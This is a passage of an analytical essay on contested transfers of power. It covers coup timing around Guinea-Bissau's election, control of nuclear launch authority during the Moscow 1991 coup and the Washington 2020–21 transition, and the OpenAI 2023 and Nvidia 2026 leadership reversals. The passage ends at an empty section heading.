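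The earlier timing in Guinea-Bissau suggests that somebody wanted to prevent an announcement, but it does not show which one. Embaló's allies had reason to stop the commission from declaring Dias the winner. Officers who opposed Embaló had reason to stop it from falsely declaring him the winner, which is close to the High Military Command's stated reason for the coup. But officers who only wanted an honest count could have guarded the tally sheets and let the commission finish. The High Military Command instead suspended the process, detained opposition politicians as well as the president, and a year later postponed the replacement election. These actions make its stated reason less credible, but they do not show that Embaló was behind the coup. The officers may have wanted power for themselves, which would have given them reason to block a winner from either party.

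### Causing a coup or setting its date

Election dates are known well in advance, so people who already want to overthrow a president can plan around them. Embaló set the vote for 23 November in a decree of 7 March 2025, according to Swissinfo's *Guinea-Bisáu celebrará elecciones presidenciales y legislativas el próximo 23 de noviembre* (2025). Any plotters had more than eight months to prepare. The country had also seen violence at other times. Gunmen surrounded the presidential palace during a cabinet meeting in February 2022, and members of the National Guard attacked a police station in December 2023. Officers who already had a plan might have picked late November because two rival claims of victory would confuse any resistance.

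A rise in coups around elections could mean that elections cause additional coups or that they only change when coups happen. Suppose 100 similar countries would have 12 coups in a year without elections, one in each month. In a year when they all vote in the same month, that month has six coups. If the other eleven months have 11 coups in total, the year has 17 and the elections have added five. If the other months have only six, the year still has 12 and the elections have only changed the timing. Counting coups only in the month of the vote would not distinguish these cases, because that month has six coups in both.

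Knutsen and colleagues come closest to examining the whole cycle. They followed 259 autocratic regimes in 115 countries from 1946 to 2008 and recorded regime breakdown by any route, including uprisings as well as coups. To separate short-term from long-term effects, they gave each election two scores that shrink over time. The short-term score halves every year, leaving 25 percent after two years and 3 percent after five. The long-term score halves every eight years, leaving 84 percent after two years and 65 percent after five.

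They found robust evidence that elections make a regime more likely to break down in the short term, and weaker evidence that regimes are safer than usual later on. They argue that elections first destabilise a regime by helping its opponents coordinate, then strengthen it by showing where opposition lies and giving the ruling party practice in organising support. But the risk would also dip later if elections only made the weakest regimes fall sooner.

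Rulers may also call elections because they are already in trouble, which would make elections look more dangerous than they are. To account for this, Knutsen and colleagues used the spread of elections among other countries as an instrument, since outside pressure can lead a ruler to hold a vote whatever his position at home. They still found the short-term effect, so it is less likely that trouble at home produced both the election and the breakdown. The result does not show whether plotters were waiting for the date, because they could also wait for an election that foreign governments had demanded.

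The distinction can be hard to draw even with a detailed history, as with Guatemala's 1982 coup. The ruling general, Romeo Lucas García, chose another general as his successor, who won the March presidential election amid accusations of fraud. Officers overthrew Lucas García on 23 March. Knutsen and colleagues suggest that the disputed vote may have set off protests that led the army to step in, or that Lucas García's choice of successor may have already divided the army. On the second reading, the coup was a dispute over succession, like the one in Zimbabwe, and the election affected when it happened more than why.

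The best evidence of what caused the Guinea-Bissau coup would be the date when the officers began to plan it. If they began only after Dias had gained Pereira's support, that would suggest that the election caused the coup, but if they began before the March decree, the election may have affected only the timing. A trial might reveal when the planning began, but the junta's charter provides for an amnesty law covering the events of 26 November.

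## Moscow 1991 and Washington 2021: control of nuclear weapons during a disputed transfer of power

A disputed transfer of power is more dangerous in a country with nuclear weapons, because somebody must control them while the dispute lasts. A nuclear arsenal is a decisive capability, a technology that could let the few who control it overcome everyone else. In August 1991, coup plotters in Moscow cut the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, off from the equipment he needed to authorise a nuclear strike. In January 2021, Donald Trump still disputed his election defeat and kept his access to the equivalent American equipment, but his most senior general, Mark Milley, called in staff to review the launch procedures.

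### Why the Soviet plotters acted in August

Mikhail Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union since 1985. By the summer of 1991 he had negotiated a Union Treaty that would give the republics much more autonomy, due to be signed on 20 August. The National Security Archive (2021), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, names that date as a major cause of the coup. *Gorbachev out of power; state of emergency declared* (UPI, 1991) reports that Anatoly Lukyanov, the chairman of the Soviet parliament, objected that the republics would collect all taxes and pass on only about 10 percent to the central government. The heads of the army and the KGB, the Soviet security service, depended on that government. If they waited until after the signing, they would have to take powers back from several republics instead of stopping one president from giving them away.

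On 18 August five officials went to Gorbachev's holiday residence at Foros, in Crimea, and asked him to endorse a state of emergency. He angrily refused, which *The August Coup* (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History) describes as the first sign that the plotters had miscalculated. They put him under house arrest. His adviser Chernyayev recorded the confinement in a diary (*Four Desperate Days*), which *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later* (Savranskaya, 2011) cites as evidence that Gorbachev would not cooperate and demanded to return to Moscow to face parliament.

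Without Gorbachev's consent, the plotters needed a reason for him not to govern. Early on 19 August, Vice-President Gennady Yanayev announced that he had taken over, citing Article 127(7) of the constitution, because Gorbachev could not perform his duties "for health reasons". The same day, the Los Angeles Times' *Yanayev Viewed as More of a Hard-Line Conservative* explained that the vice-president had few clear powers except to stand in for a president who died, resigned or became incapacitated.

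Gorbachev was not ill. Yanayev told reporters only that Gorbachev was "very tired" and might take office again, according to an Associated Press report that WTOP (2021) republished. Ben Ali, who used a similar pretext in Tunisia, took his oath before parliament within hours. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the Moscow plotters instead promised a parliamentary vote on the state of emergency for 27 August. For eight days, officials would have to decide whether to obey Yanayev, although parliament had not confirmed his claim and he had said that Gorbachev might return.

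### What happened to Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase

The fullest account of the president's nuclear equipment comes from testimony that Soviet prosecutors collected after the coup, which Tsypkin (2004) translates and analyses in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*. The briefcase, code-named Cheget, contained a terminal for authorising the use of nuclear weapons. Nine General Staff officers had travelled to Crimea with it, and three at a time kept watch in a guesthouse about 100 metres from Gorbachev's house. The officers took orders only from the president, but the KGB ran his telephone lines and decided who could enter the grounds.

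At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August the officers' lines went dead. General Valentin Varennikov, the commander of the ground forces and one of the plotters, told the senior officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, that this was as it should be, that it would last 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew about it. Kirillov kept trying to reach Moscow and failed. He asked the general in charge of the president's KGB guards what was happening and was told it was none of his business.

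In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev commanded the General Staff division responsible for the president's link to the nuclear forces. He learned of the break in the link soon after 5 p.m. The next morning, a duty officer told him that a rockslide near Foros had damaged the cable. Boldyrev had just heard on the radio that an emergency committee had taken power, and he guessed that the rockslide story was false. At 8:30 a.m. his superior ordered him to bring the terminal and its crew back to Moscow. He could not call the officers to pass on the order until a deputy head of the KGB allowed it.

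The off-duty officers knew even less. Their quarters in a nearby town had no radio, television or telephone, and their commander learned of the coup when a border guard lent him a transistor radio. He knew the story about Gorbachev's health was false, because the president was due to fly to Moscow that day and nobody had cancelled the flight. He still obeyed the order to leave. By 2 p.m. the crew had left the residence with the terminal, and at 7:40 p.m. they flew it to Moscow with its memory erased. According to The Moscow Times, Gorbachev had no working terminal until he returned to Moscow in the early hours of 22 August, a gap of more than three days.

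The KGB cut Gorbachev off by switching off the telephones and closing the gate of his residence. It did not have to break a code or fight the officers who guarded the nuclear briefcase. Tsypkin attributes the officers' compliance to decades of fear of the KGB. They also had nobody to appeal to, because the KGB controlled every line out of the residence.

### Who could still have launched a strike?

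The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, had the other two terminals. Yazov helped lead the coup. Tsypkin counts Moiseyev as a supporter too, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) corrected its own report that he was one, because this had not been established. Gorbachev said that Moiseyev had not supported the coup. The plotters therefore held at least one of the three terminals and possibly two.

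The plotters do not seem to have been able to use the nuclear briefcases. Boldyrev testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system. Once the president's briefcase was out of use, operators in Moscow also deactivated the other two and kept Vice-President Yanayev off the network leaders would use to discuss a launch. Under the Soviet succession rules, Yanayev should have received a backup briefcase, but only the military could activate it, and Tsypkin finds no evidence that this happened. The commanders of the missile forces, the navy and the air force doubted that the coup would succeed and reportedly agreed to stop the plotters from sending orders to the nuclear forces.

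But the weapons still worked. Yuri Maslyukov, head of the commission supervising the defence industry, said that the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president. Boldyrev's testimony appears to contradict this, unless it described only the normal procedure. If Maslyukov was right, the restraint of a few officers may have mattered as much as the equipment.

Those officers had good reason to wait. A commander who gave Yanayev a briefcase could not later have denied supporting the coup, while one who delayed could serve whichever side won. By 19 August Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, was leading the resistance in Moscow, and Savranskaya reports that important army units eventually disobeyed the plotters. The coup collapsed on 21 August. If the plotters had looked stronger, or if parliament had confirmed Yanayev at once, the same officers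 might have followed the succession rule and given him the means to authorise a launch.

On 2 September the American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the weapons during the coup. Gorbachev replied "Absolutely," according to a record that the National Security Archive published, but Nunn was not reassured. Gorbachev himself could not have given an order during the coup, though the weapons may well have stayed under central control.

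### Washington: a disputed successor

In the United States, the dispute was about who would be the next president. Joe Biden defeated President Donald Trump in the election of 3 November 2020, and Trump refused to accept the result. The formal transition could not begin until the head of the General Services Administration, which manages government property, recognised an apparent winner. She did so on 23 November, 16 days after the main news organisations had projected Biden's victory. Until then, Biden's team could not use federal transition money or work officially with government departments.

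Trump also dismissed his defence secretary, Mark Esper, on 9 November and named Christopher Miller as acting secretary. Two days later General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer, received a signed order to withdraw all American troops from Afghanistan by 15 January. The administration rescinded the order after officials discussed the risks, and a new order on 17 November kept 2,500 troops there. Milley described both orders in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Conclusion of Military Operations in Afghanistan* (2021). Replacing the first order took six days, whereas the procedure for a nuclear launch allows only minutes.

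On 3 January 2021 all ten living former defence secretaries, including Esper, published a letter in The Washington Post (Carter, Cheney and colleagues, *All 10 living former defense secretaries*). They wrote that the time for questioning the results had passed, warned that anyone who used the armed forces to settle the election could face criminal penalties, and called on Miller and his subordinates to help the new administration take office. Seyler (2021), in *Defense secretaries' letter warning Trump was signed by all*, reported that Eric Edelman, a former defence official, drafted the letter in consultation with Dick Cheney and collected every signature within two days. The letter had no legal force, but it may have made it less risky for each officer to refuse, by giving him reason to expect that others would refuse too.

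Congress met on 6 January to count the electoral votes. Trump had pressed Vice-President Mike Pence, who presided over the count, to reject votes from states that Biden had won, and Pence had refused. A crowd of Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol and stopped the count for several hours. Congress confirmed Biden's victory early the next morning.

Scholars disagree on whether the events in Washington were an attempted coup. Trump was the sitting executive on 6 January, so an illegal attempt to keep him in office would be a self-coup, not a coup attempt as Powell and Thyne define it. The Cline Center, which uses broader categories, classed the attack on the Capitol as an attempted coup. Others prefer to call it a riot or an insurrection, arguing that no army or police unit took part and that the crowd had no means of governing. The answer also depends on whether a scholar is judging the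 afternoon's attack or the weeks of pressure on Pence and state officials.

### Did General Milley exceed his role?

On 8 January Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, telephoned Milley to ask about the president's ability to launch nuclear weapons. In a memorandum for Congress, *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, Milley (2021) recalls telling her that only the president could order a launch but that he could not carry one out alone. Milley also assured her there was no chance of an "illegal, unauthorized or accidental launch". He then met the vice-chairman, a watch officer from the National Military Command Center and other staff to review the procedures. He described the meeting as a refresher on what staff practised daily and denied that he was trying to change the process.

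*Peril*, a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, describes a more forceful meeting. Milley told the officers to follow the procedure whatever anyone told them, and added, "And I'm part of that procedure" (quoted in Defense One, 2021). He asked each officer to agree aloud and regarded the answers as "an oath", according to The Japan Times (2021).

Some commentators see the meeting as a safeguard. Brooks, in *Milley's calls reflect crisis; just not military one*, argues that Milley acted to protect democracy. The Arms Control Association's *The Military Role in Nuclear Command and Control* argues that the launch process already contains a military check. Milley's memorandum describes one such check, a "decision conference" in which the defence secretary, the chairman, lawyers and others verify an order and discuss whether it is legal and proportionate. On this reading, Milley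 only told his staff not to skip a required step.

Others think Milley claimed a power he did not have. Carrie Lee of the US Army War College argued in Good Authority that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs is only an adviser, so he could not require officers to check a launch order with him. She feared that later generals would treat his conduct as permission to ignore a president. Outside the Beltway's *Milley's Soft Coup* is similarly critical, though "soft coup" is a loose description because Milley did not try to remove Trump. Lee also cited a 2019 survey in which Americans who disapproved of Trump were much more willing to let the military decide on the use of force. Under Barack Obama, Republicans had been three times as likely as Democrats to take that view. Public support for a general who resists a president therefore seems to depend partly on who the president is.

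The two sides also differ over what Milley meant by "do the procedure". He stayed within his role if he meant that officers should hold the usual conference, but he was giving himself a veto if he meant that they should not act until he agreed. *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?* (Greenberg and Jacobson, 2021) found that the law leaves the chairman out of the chain of command, but Defense Department guidelines include him in the discussion before a launch.

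Milley told Miller about Pelosi's call at once, which makes it less likely that he was hiding a plan, but his memorandum does not mention telling Miller what he had said to the officers. According to Mediaite's *'Extraordinary Moment'*, he later confirmed to the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol that Pelosi's account of the call, in which he agreed with her that Trump was "crazy", was accurate. This makes it more plausible that he meant the meeting as a precaution against Trump, but it does not show that he would have blocked an order from Trump, who never gave one.

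Lee also objected to Milley's calls to his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, which she thought usurped civilian decisions. She wrote before Milley told a Senate committee that Esper had directed the first call, on 30 October, and that Milley had coordinated the second, on 8 January, with Miller's staff. Eleven people attended the second call, and Milley told the secretary of state and the White House chief of staff about it soon afterwards. If his account is accurate, the calls are weak evidence that he was acting on his own.

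### Who may authorise a launch, and who can block it?

In the United States only the president may authorise a launch. The political scientist Vipin Narang explained the procedure to Saunders (2021), in *There was no legal way to stop Trump*:

1. The president contacts the duty officer at the National Military Command Center through a military aide.
2. He proves his identity with a code from a card that he carries.
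3. The duty officer checks the code and confirms that the strike plan is valid.
4. The duty officer sends the order directly to the missile crews, submarines and bombers.

Narang says that no law requires the president to consult anyone, whereas Milley calls the decision conference a requirement. Both may be right, because the requirement comes from directives within the executive branch, which a president could probably change or ignore. Even when the conference takes place, its members can only advise the president.

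The duty officer or a missile crew could physically block a launch by refusing to act, but Narang says that refusing a valid order would be illegal. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger may have told commanders to check with him before obeying unusual orders from President Richard Nixon. Narang notes that this would have been lawful for conventional forces, whose orders pass through the defense secretary, but not for nuclear weapons.

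Officers also have more room to interpret a request for conventional forces than a coded nuclear order. In quotations published by the Committee on House Administration, Miller recalled Trump saying that they would need 10,000 troops the next day, 6 January, and told investigators that he took this as banter. The January 6 Select Committee heard that, during protests in June 2020, a plan to use helicopters for surveillance had become an instruction to fly low over the crowd by the time it reached one pilot. A coded nuclear order prevents this kind of confusion, but it also leaves no delay in which somebody might object.

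Codes, locks and guards protect nuclear weapons against outsiders. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that before the 1991 coup, Soviet officials had taken precautions against a breakaway republic or a terrorist group seizing a weapon. Such measures offer little protection against a security service that controls the president's telephones, and none against a president who has the right codes. In 2021, Pelosi was worried that the US president himself might order a reckless launch. Milley assured her that an unauthorised launch was impossible, but an order from the president would have been authorised.

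A rule that protects against the lawful holder has to give somebody else a vote. Narang says that Russia requires one in addition to President Vladimir Putin's. The drawback is that anyone whose consent is necessary can also prevent a legitimate response to an attack. Suppose three officials each have a 5 percent chance of wanting to misuse the weapons and a 10 percent chance of being out of reach in a crisis, and that these chances are independent. (The numbers are invented.)

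| Who must agree | Chance that the weapons can be misused | Chance that nobody can authorise their use |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| One named official | 5% | 10% |
| Any two of the three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27.1% |

Requiring any two of the three officials is safer in both respects than relying on one named official, provided they act independently, which conspirators do not. If there is a 5 percent chance that the same two officials join one plot, the chance of misuse under the two-person rule is at least 5 percent, no better than with a single holder who has a 5 percent chance of joining. This is why Moiseyev's loyalty mattered in 1991. If he and Yazov had both backed the coup, a rule requiring any two of the three terminals would have given the plotters control.

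When two people claim the office, a code can prove only that its user has the right card, so somebody else has to decide whose card works. In the United States, a fixed time settles this. Trump flew to Florida on the morning of 20 January 2021 with a military aide and a nuclear briefcase, but his codes expired at noon, when Biden's became valid. The electoral count mattered because it determined whose codes the military would activate. Soviet officers had a succession rule, but no trusted body had applied it, so they had to judge Yanayev's claim themselves.

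If authority over nuclear weapons passes automatically to a deputy when the president's communications are cut, the deputy has a reason to cut them, which is a version of the crown prince problem. If authority lapses instead, a foreign enemy has a reason to cut them before attacking. The Soviet rules passed authority to the vice-president, but in 1991 the officers let it lapse.

### What changed afterwards

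Tsypkin, writing in 2004, knew of no changes to the Russian system of nuclear command, but control of the president's guards and telephones had changed. Yeltsin broke up the KGB and put these services into separate agencies. Putin later returned some functions to its main successor, the FSB, but kept his bodyguards, communications and bunkers outside it. When Yeltsin had heart surgery in 1996, he gave the nuclear briefcase to his prime minister and took it back when he woke. These arrangements make it harder for one service to isolate a president, but they don't restrain a president who misuses his authority.

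The coup also led the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce the number of weapons whose control was in doubt. More than 3,000 strategic warheads were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, and 14 of the 15 republics had shorter-range weapons. Some American officials were not alarmed, including Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, who thought that dividing the strategic arsenal among several republics could help by making any attack smaller. President George H. W. Bush nevertheless announced unilateral cuts on 27 September 1991, and Gorbachev answered with his own on 5 October. The National Security Archive estimates that without these cuts, hundreds or even thousands of warheads would have remained in more than a dozen republics when the Soviet Union dissolved in December. Nunn's visit to Moscow also led to an American programme that helped remove the weapons from Ukraine,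 Kazakhstan and Belarus.

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Electoral Count Reform and Presidential Transition Improvement Act, which states that the vice-president's role in counting electoral votes is purely ministerial. An objection to a state's votes now needs the support of one fifth of the members of each chamber, rather than one member of each. The act also prevents a delay in transition support like that of November 2020. If more than one candidate has not conceded five days after the election, each can receive support until the winner is clear. The act left the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons unchanged, so a defeated president keeps it until noon on his last day in office.

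## OpenAI 2023 and Nvidia 2026: sudden leadership changes at AI companies

The Soviet plotters of 1991 failed partly because important army units would not obey them. Company directors also depend on other people's cooperation, though they work with votes and contracts rather than soldiers. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days. In November 2026 Jensen Huang, the co-founder of Nvidia, resigned as chief executive, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that train and run AI models, though it does not lead in building the models.

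### Four votes against Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit organisation. It restructured in 2019 to raise capital, but the non-profit's board still governed the whole group. According to OpenAI (2023), most of the directors were independent and held no shares. Microsoft, the largest investor and the supplier of OpenAI's computing power, had no vote on who should run the company.

The board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November 2023 Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and said they expected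 a seamless transition while they searched for a permanent successor. They expected Brockman to stay as president, but he resigned within hours.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders or letting Altman answer the board's concerns, and had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilise the company.

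OpenAI's board removed Altman without warning, so he had no time to organise a defence, but the directors also had no time to find allies. Officers who plan a coup usually recruit some troops first. OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to remove Altman but had apparently not made sure that the staff and Microsoft would accept their decision.

### Three chief executives in three days

During the crisis, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction. She replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to trial evidence reported by Fortune (2026).

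Murati soon began working to bring Altman back, and over the weekend the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft offered to hire Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow him there, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, now wanted him back and signed too.

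On 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman and Brockman would return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The technology executive Bret Taylor joined as chair and the economist Larry Summers as a director.

Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024, along with three more new directors. The company commissioned an independent review of the crisis, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. When Altman and Taylor wrote to the staff about the settlement, Altman thanked D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner for working with him to reach it. He also credited Shear with a "key and constructive role" and said that Microsoft had been ready to take in the whole company if the talks failed.

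### Two accounts of the dismissal

Much of what is known about the directors' reasons comes from Toner. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'* (Zeff, 2024) describes an interview in which she said that two executives came to the board in October 2023 with serious allegations and told directors they could not trust Altman. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reports that she also accused him of lying to other directors in an attempt to push her off the board.

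More testimony emerged in 2026 from Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he co-founded, and its leaders of betraying the company's non-profit mission. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported in The Verge that she said a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty had led to the dismissal. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year.

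Murati's evidence supports part of the directors' case. In recorded testimony, she said Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Musk's lawyers were trying to discredit Altman (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026), so they had reason to highlight the most damaging statements. But Murati had helped bring Altman back, so her criticism is hard to dismiss as a defeated opponent's complaint.

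Altman denied the central charge, testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He spoke of misunderstandings and criticised how the directors had removed him.

WilmerHale's findings partly support each side. The firm concluded that the directors' public statement had accurately given their reasons, and that a loss of trust had caused the dismissal, not worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, as OODA Loop (2024) reports. OpenAI published only a summary of the report, so outsiders cannot check whether the evidence supports either side's account. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley objected that the company had not shared the full report even with its own staff and had not explained how the firm reached its conclusion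 about Altman.

Altman's supporters put more weight on what would have happened without him. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if he had not returned, and that she had acted quickly to prevent it. She could think this and still distrust him, and many of the employees who signed the letter may have felt the same way. Their signatures are therefore better evidence that they wanted to save the company than that they thought the board's complaints were false.

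Toner gave the court a less flattering account of Murati, who in her view had waited to see which side would win without realising that the outcome depended on her. If Toner is right, Murati had partial control over whether the collapse she feared would happen. As interim chief executive, she might have persuaded some employees to wait by publicly backing the board.

Neither side had changed its mind by November 2026. Toner said she would "of course" vote the same way again, and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She also said people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. In an interview the same month, Altman attributed the staff's support to their shared mission rather than anything particular about himself. Like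 Toner, he said he disliked excessive concentrations of power, Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026) reports. As a remedy, Toner wants different structures that involve more people in decisions, while Altman wants several AI companies to compete.

### How the staff overruled the board

The crisis was a contested succession, not a coup. The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman and nobody used force, and the board agreed to his return, though under heavy pressure. The board had the formal right to choose a chief executive, but the company could not work without its employees, its investors' money and Microsoft's computers. In selectorate theory's terms, the four directors were a majority of the official selectorate but lacked the support of the winning coalition.

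The employees' strongest weapon was the threat to leave together. Each one had to guess what the others would do, because a job at OpenAI would lose much of its value if most colleagues left. In an invented example, staying is worth 100 to an employee if most of the others stay and 20 if most of them go. If p is the chance that most will go, staying is worth:

20p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 80p

If the employee's best alternative is an ordinary job worth 30, leaving is better only when p is above 87.5 percent. If it is a job at Microsoft alongside the old team, which might be worth 60, leaving is better once p passes 50 percent. Microsoft's offer therefore made the threat to leave more believable, even if few employees wanted to work there. Each new signature on the letter then led the remaining staff to raise their estimate of p.

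Nobody found out how many signatories would have resigned, because the dispute was settled before they had to follow through. Signing was a much smaller step than resigning. The directors could have treated the threat as a bluff, but if they were wrong, they would have been left in charge of a company with about 70 employees.

The independent directors were also under pressure from inside the company. Toner later said that an OpenAI lawyer had tried to intimidate her during the crisis (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members*). The directors held no shares, which kept money from influencing their judgement but also left them with nothing to offer anyone who stayed loyal to them.

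### Who controlled the models?

OpenAI's public documents do not say who had access to its models during those days. The announcement of the dismissal, the summary of WilmerHale's review and the messages from Altman and Taylor do not mention whether the company withdrew Altman's or Brockman's access to its systems. They also do not say who could copy the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), start or stop a training run, or change other people's permissions.

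According to the announcement, Murati already led research, product and safety, so the people who ran the systems probably reported to her both before and after Friday's change. But Shear came from outside the company, and the documents don't show whether he gained authority over the systems when he replaced her as interim chief executive. Staff had threatened to walk out, so he may have had little practical control over anything technical.

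Altman told the staff that OpenAI had not lost a single customer. This suggests its products kept working, but it does not show who could have changed or stopped them. The documents record no threat by Microsoft to cut off computing power. Microsoft's known contribution was the offer of jobs, though everyone involved knew that OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers.

The public record on OpenAI is much less detailed than what investigators established about Moscow in 1991. Soviet officers testified to the minute their telephone lines went dead and described the flight that took Gorbachev's nuclear terminal back to the capital. WilmerHale may have asked similar questions at OpenAI, but its task was to review the dismissal. That its published summary does not discuss the security of the models is therefore not evidence that they were secure, or that anyone tried to misuse them.

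### Nvidia's eleven days without its founder

Huang had led Nvidia for 33 years when the company announced his resignation on 12 November 2026. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) states that he left after press reports of affairs with an Nvidia executive and with a Chinese technology executive whom US officials reportedly believe to be a spy. A person familiar with the matter told Hindustan Times that Nvidia's directors had met to discuss removing him (*Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation*), so it is unclear how freely he resigned.

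The board made Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, interim chief executive and let her keep her old job. It also appointed its first chair, Harvey Jones, a former head of the software company Synopsys. The board said it would consider candidates from inside and outside the company, and that operations, customer commitments and the product roadmap would "continue without interruption".

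No permanent successor was ready. Two days later, the board was still choosing a search firm and had not formally approached any candidates, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Says It Is Selecting a Firm for Permanent CEO Search* (2026). The article also cites a Financial Times report that directors had contacted Rene Haas, the head of chip designer Arm.

On 17 November Huang said he was willing to come back. The same day, Jones told investors that the board had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO", according to Gulf News' *Nvidia board will not reinstate Jensen Huang as chief*. Kress described the situation as "business as usual". Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than twice the figure a year earlier, but the quarter had ended on 25 October, before Huang left, so the result does not show how well the company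 ran without him. Kress also raised the growth forecast for the following fiscal year from 70 to 75 percent, which is slightly better evidence that management expected no immediate damage.

The following day, senior executives joined Kress on stage at a staff meeting to show that the company was moving on. Four days after that, on Sunday 22 November, the directors voted unanimously to bring Huang back as chief executive, president and board member, and they announced the decision on Monday morning. Mint's *Nvidia Board decided to reinstate Jensen Huang on Sunday* cites a Bloomberg report that the plan came together within hours and that Kress and other senior executives were not included in the deliberations.

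### Who brought Huang back?

Part of the pressure came from investors and technology executives. Two fund managers whose firms held billions of dollars of Nvidia stock wrote to the board on 14 November and asked for a slow search that left room for Huang's return. *'A handshake with Jensen'* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Musk and other well-known executives signed an open letter demanding his return. The letter's organisers said it had more than 200,000 signatures, about 10,000 of them from people who identified themselves as Nvidia employees, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026). As far as these reports show, Nvidia's employees only asked for their chief executive back, whereas nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave for a named rival.

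Musk argued that Huang was hard to replace because many of Nvidia's deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract". Nvidia has bought stakes in companies that use its chips and guaranteed some of their data-centre deals. In August 2026, for example, it agreed to provide up to $105 billion in financing for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease. A partner who relied on Huang's word would be like a dictator's supporter who does not know whether the next leader will keep him. But Musk was campaigning for Huang and did not say which deals he meant. Financing on that scale also normally involves written contracts.

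President Donald Trump claimed more direct influence. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he said, adding that he had "basically" been "represented at the board" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). An anonymous source said Vice-President JD Vance had spent the weekend making Trump's case to directors, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

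The directors instead said that they had met Huang and were satisfied with his candour, and that information from senior government officials had convinced them his return posed no risk to national security. The two accounts are compatible, because the administration could have been pressuring the board while also answering its main objection, and Trump had reason to exaggerate his own part.

The timing suggests that government influence affected the board's decision. The investors' campaign had begun within hours of the resignation, and the board had publicly resisted it on 17 November. Good financial results had removed some of the urgency. The White House reportedly became involved only over the following weekend. The search may also have gone badly, since some candidates had ruled themselves out. Haas's pledge on Monday to stay at Arm until 2033 probably did not affect the vote, because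 the board had already decided, though he could have declined privately before then.

Nvidia's shares rose more than 31 percent to $165.05 on the day of the announcement. Some of that increase shows how much investors valued Huang, but some may reflect relief that the government saw no security risk, which would have helped Nvidia whoever ran it.

In CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026), a corporate-governance expert said the decision showed a "lack of courage". Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the administration which officials had spoken to the board and what they had said. California's attorney general, who had subpoenaed Nvidia on 19 November about whether its chips had reached China, said Huang's return did not answer his questions.

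The board kept some of its changes from Huang's absence. Jones remained chair, and an independent committee continued investigating whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang. The company also has a new board committee on national security and export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to a committee of directors, according to Business Standard's *After 11 days as interim CEO*. Huang therefore returned to a board with more formal means of supervising him, though the same directors had reversed their decision about him in five days.

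### OpenAI's gradual reshuffle in 2026

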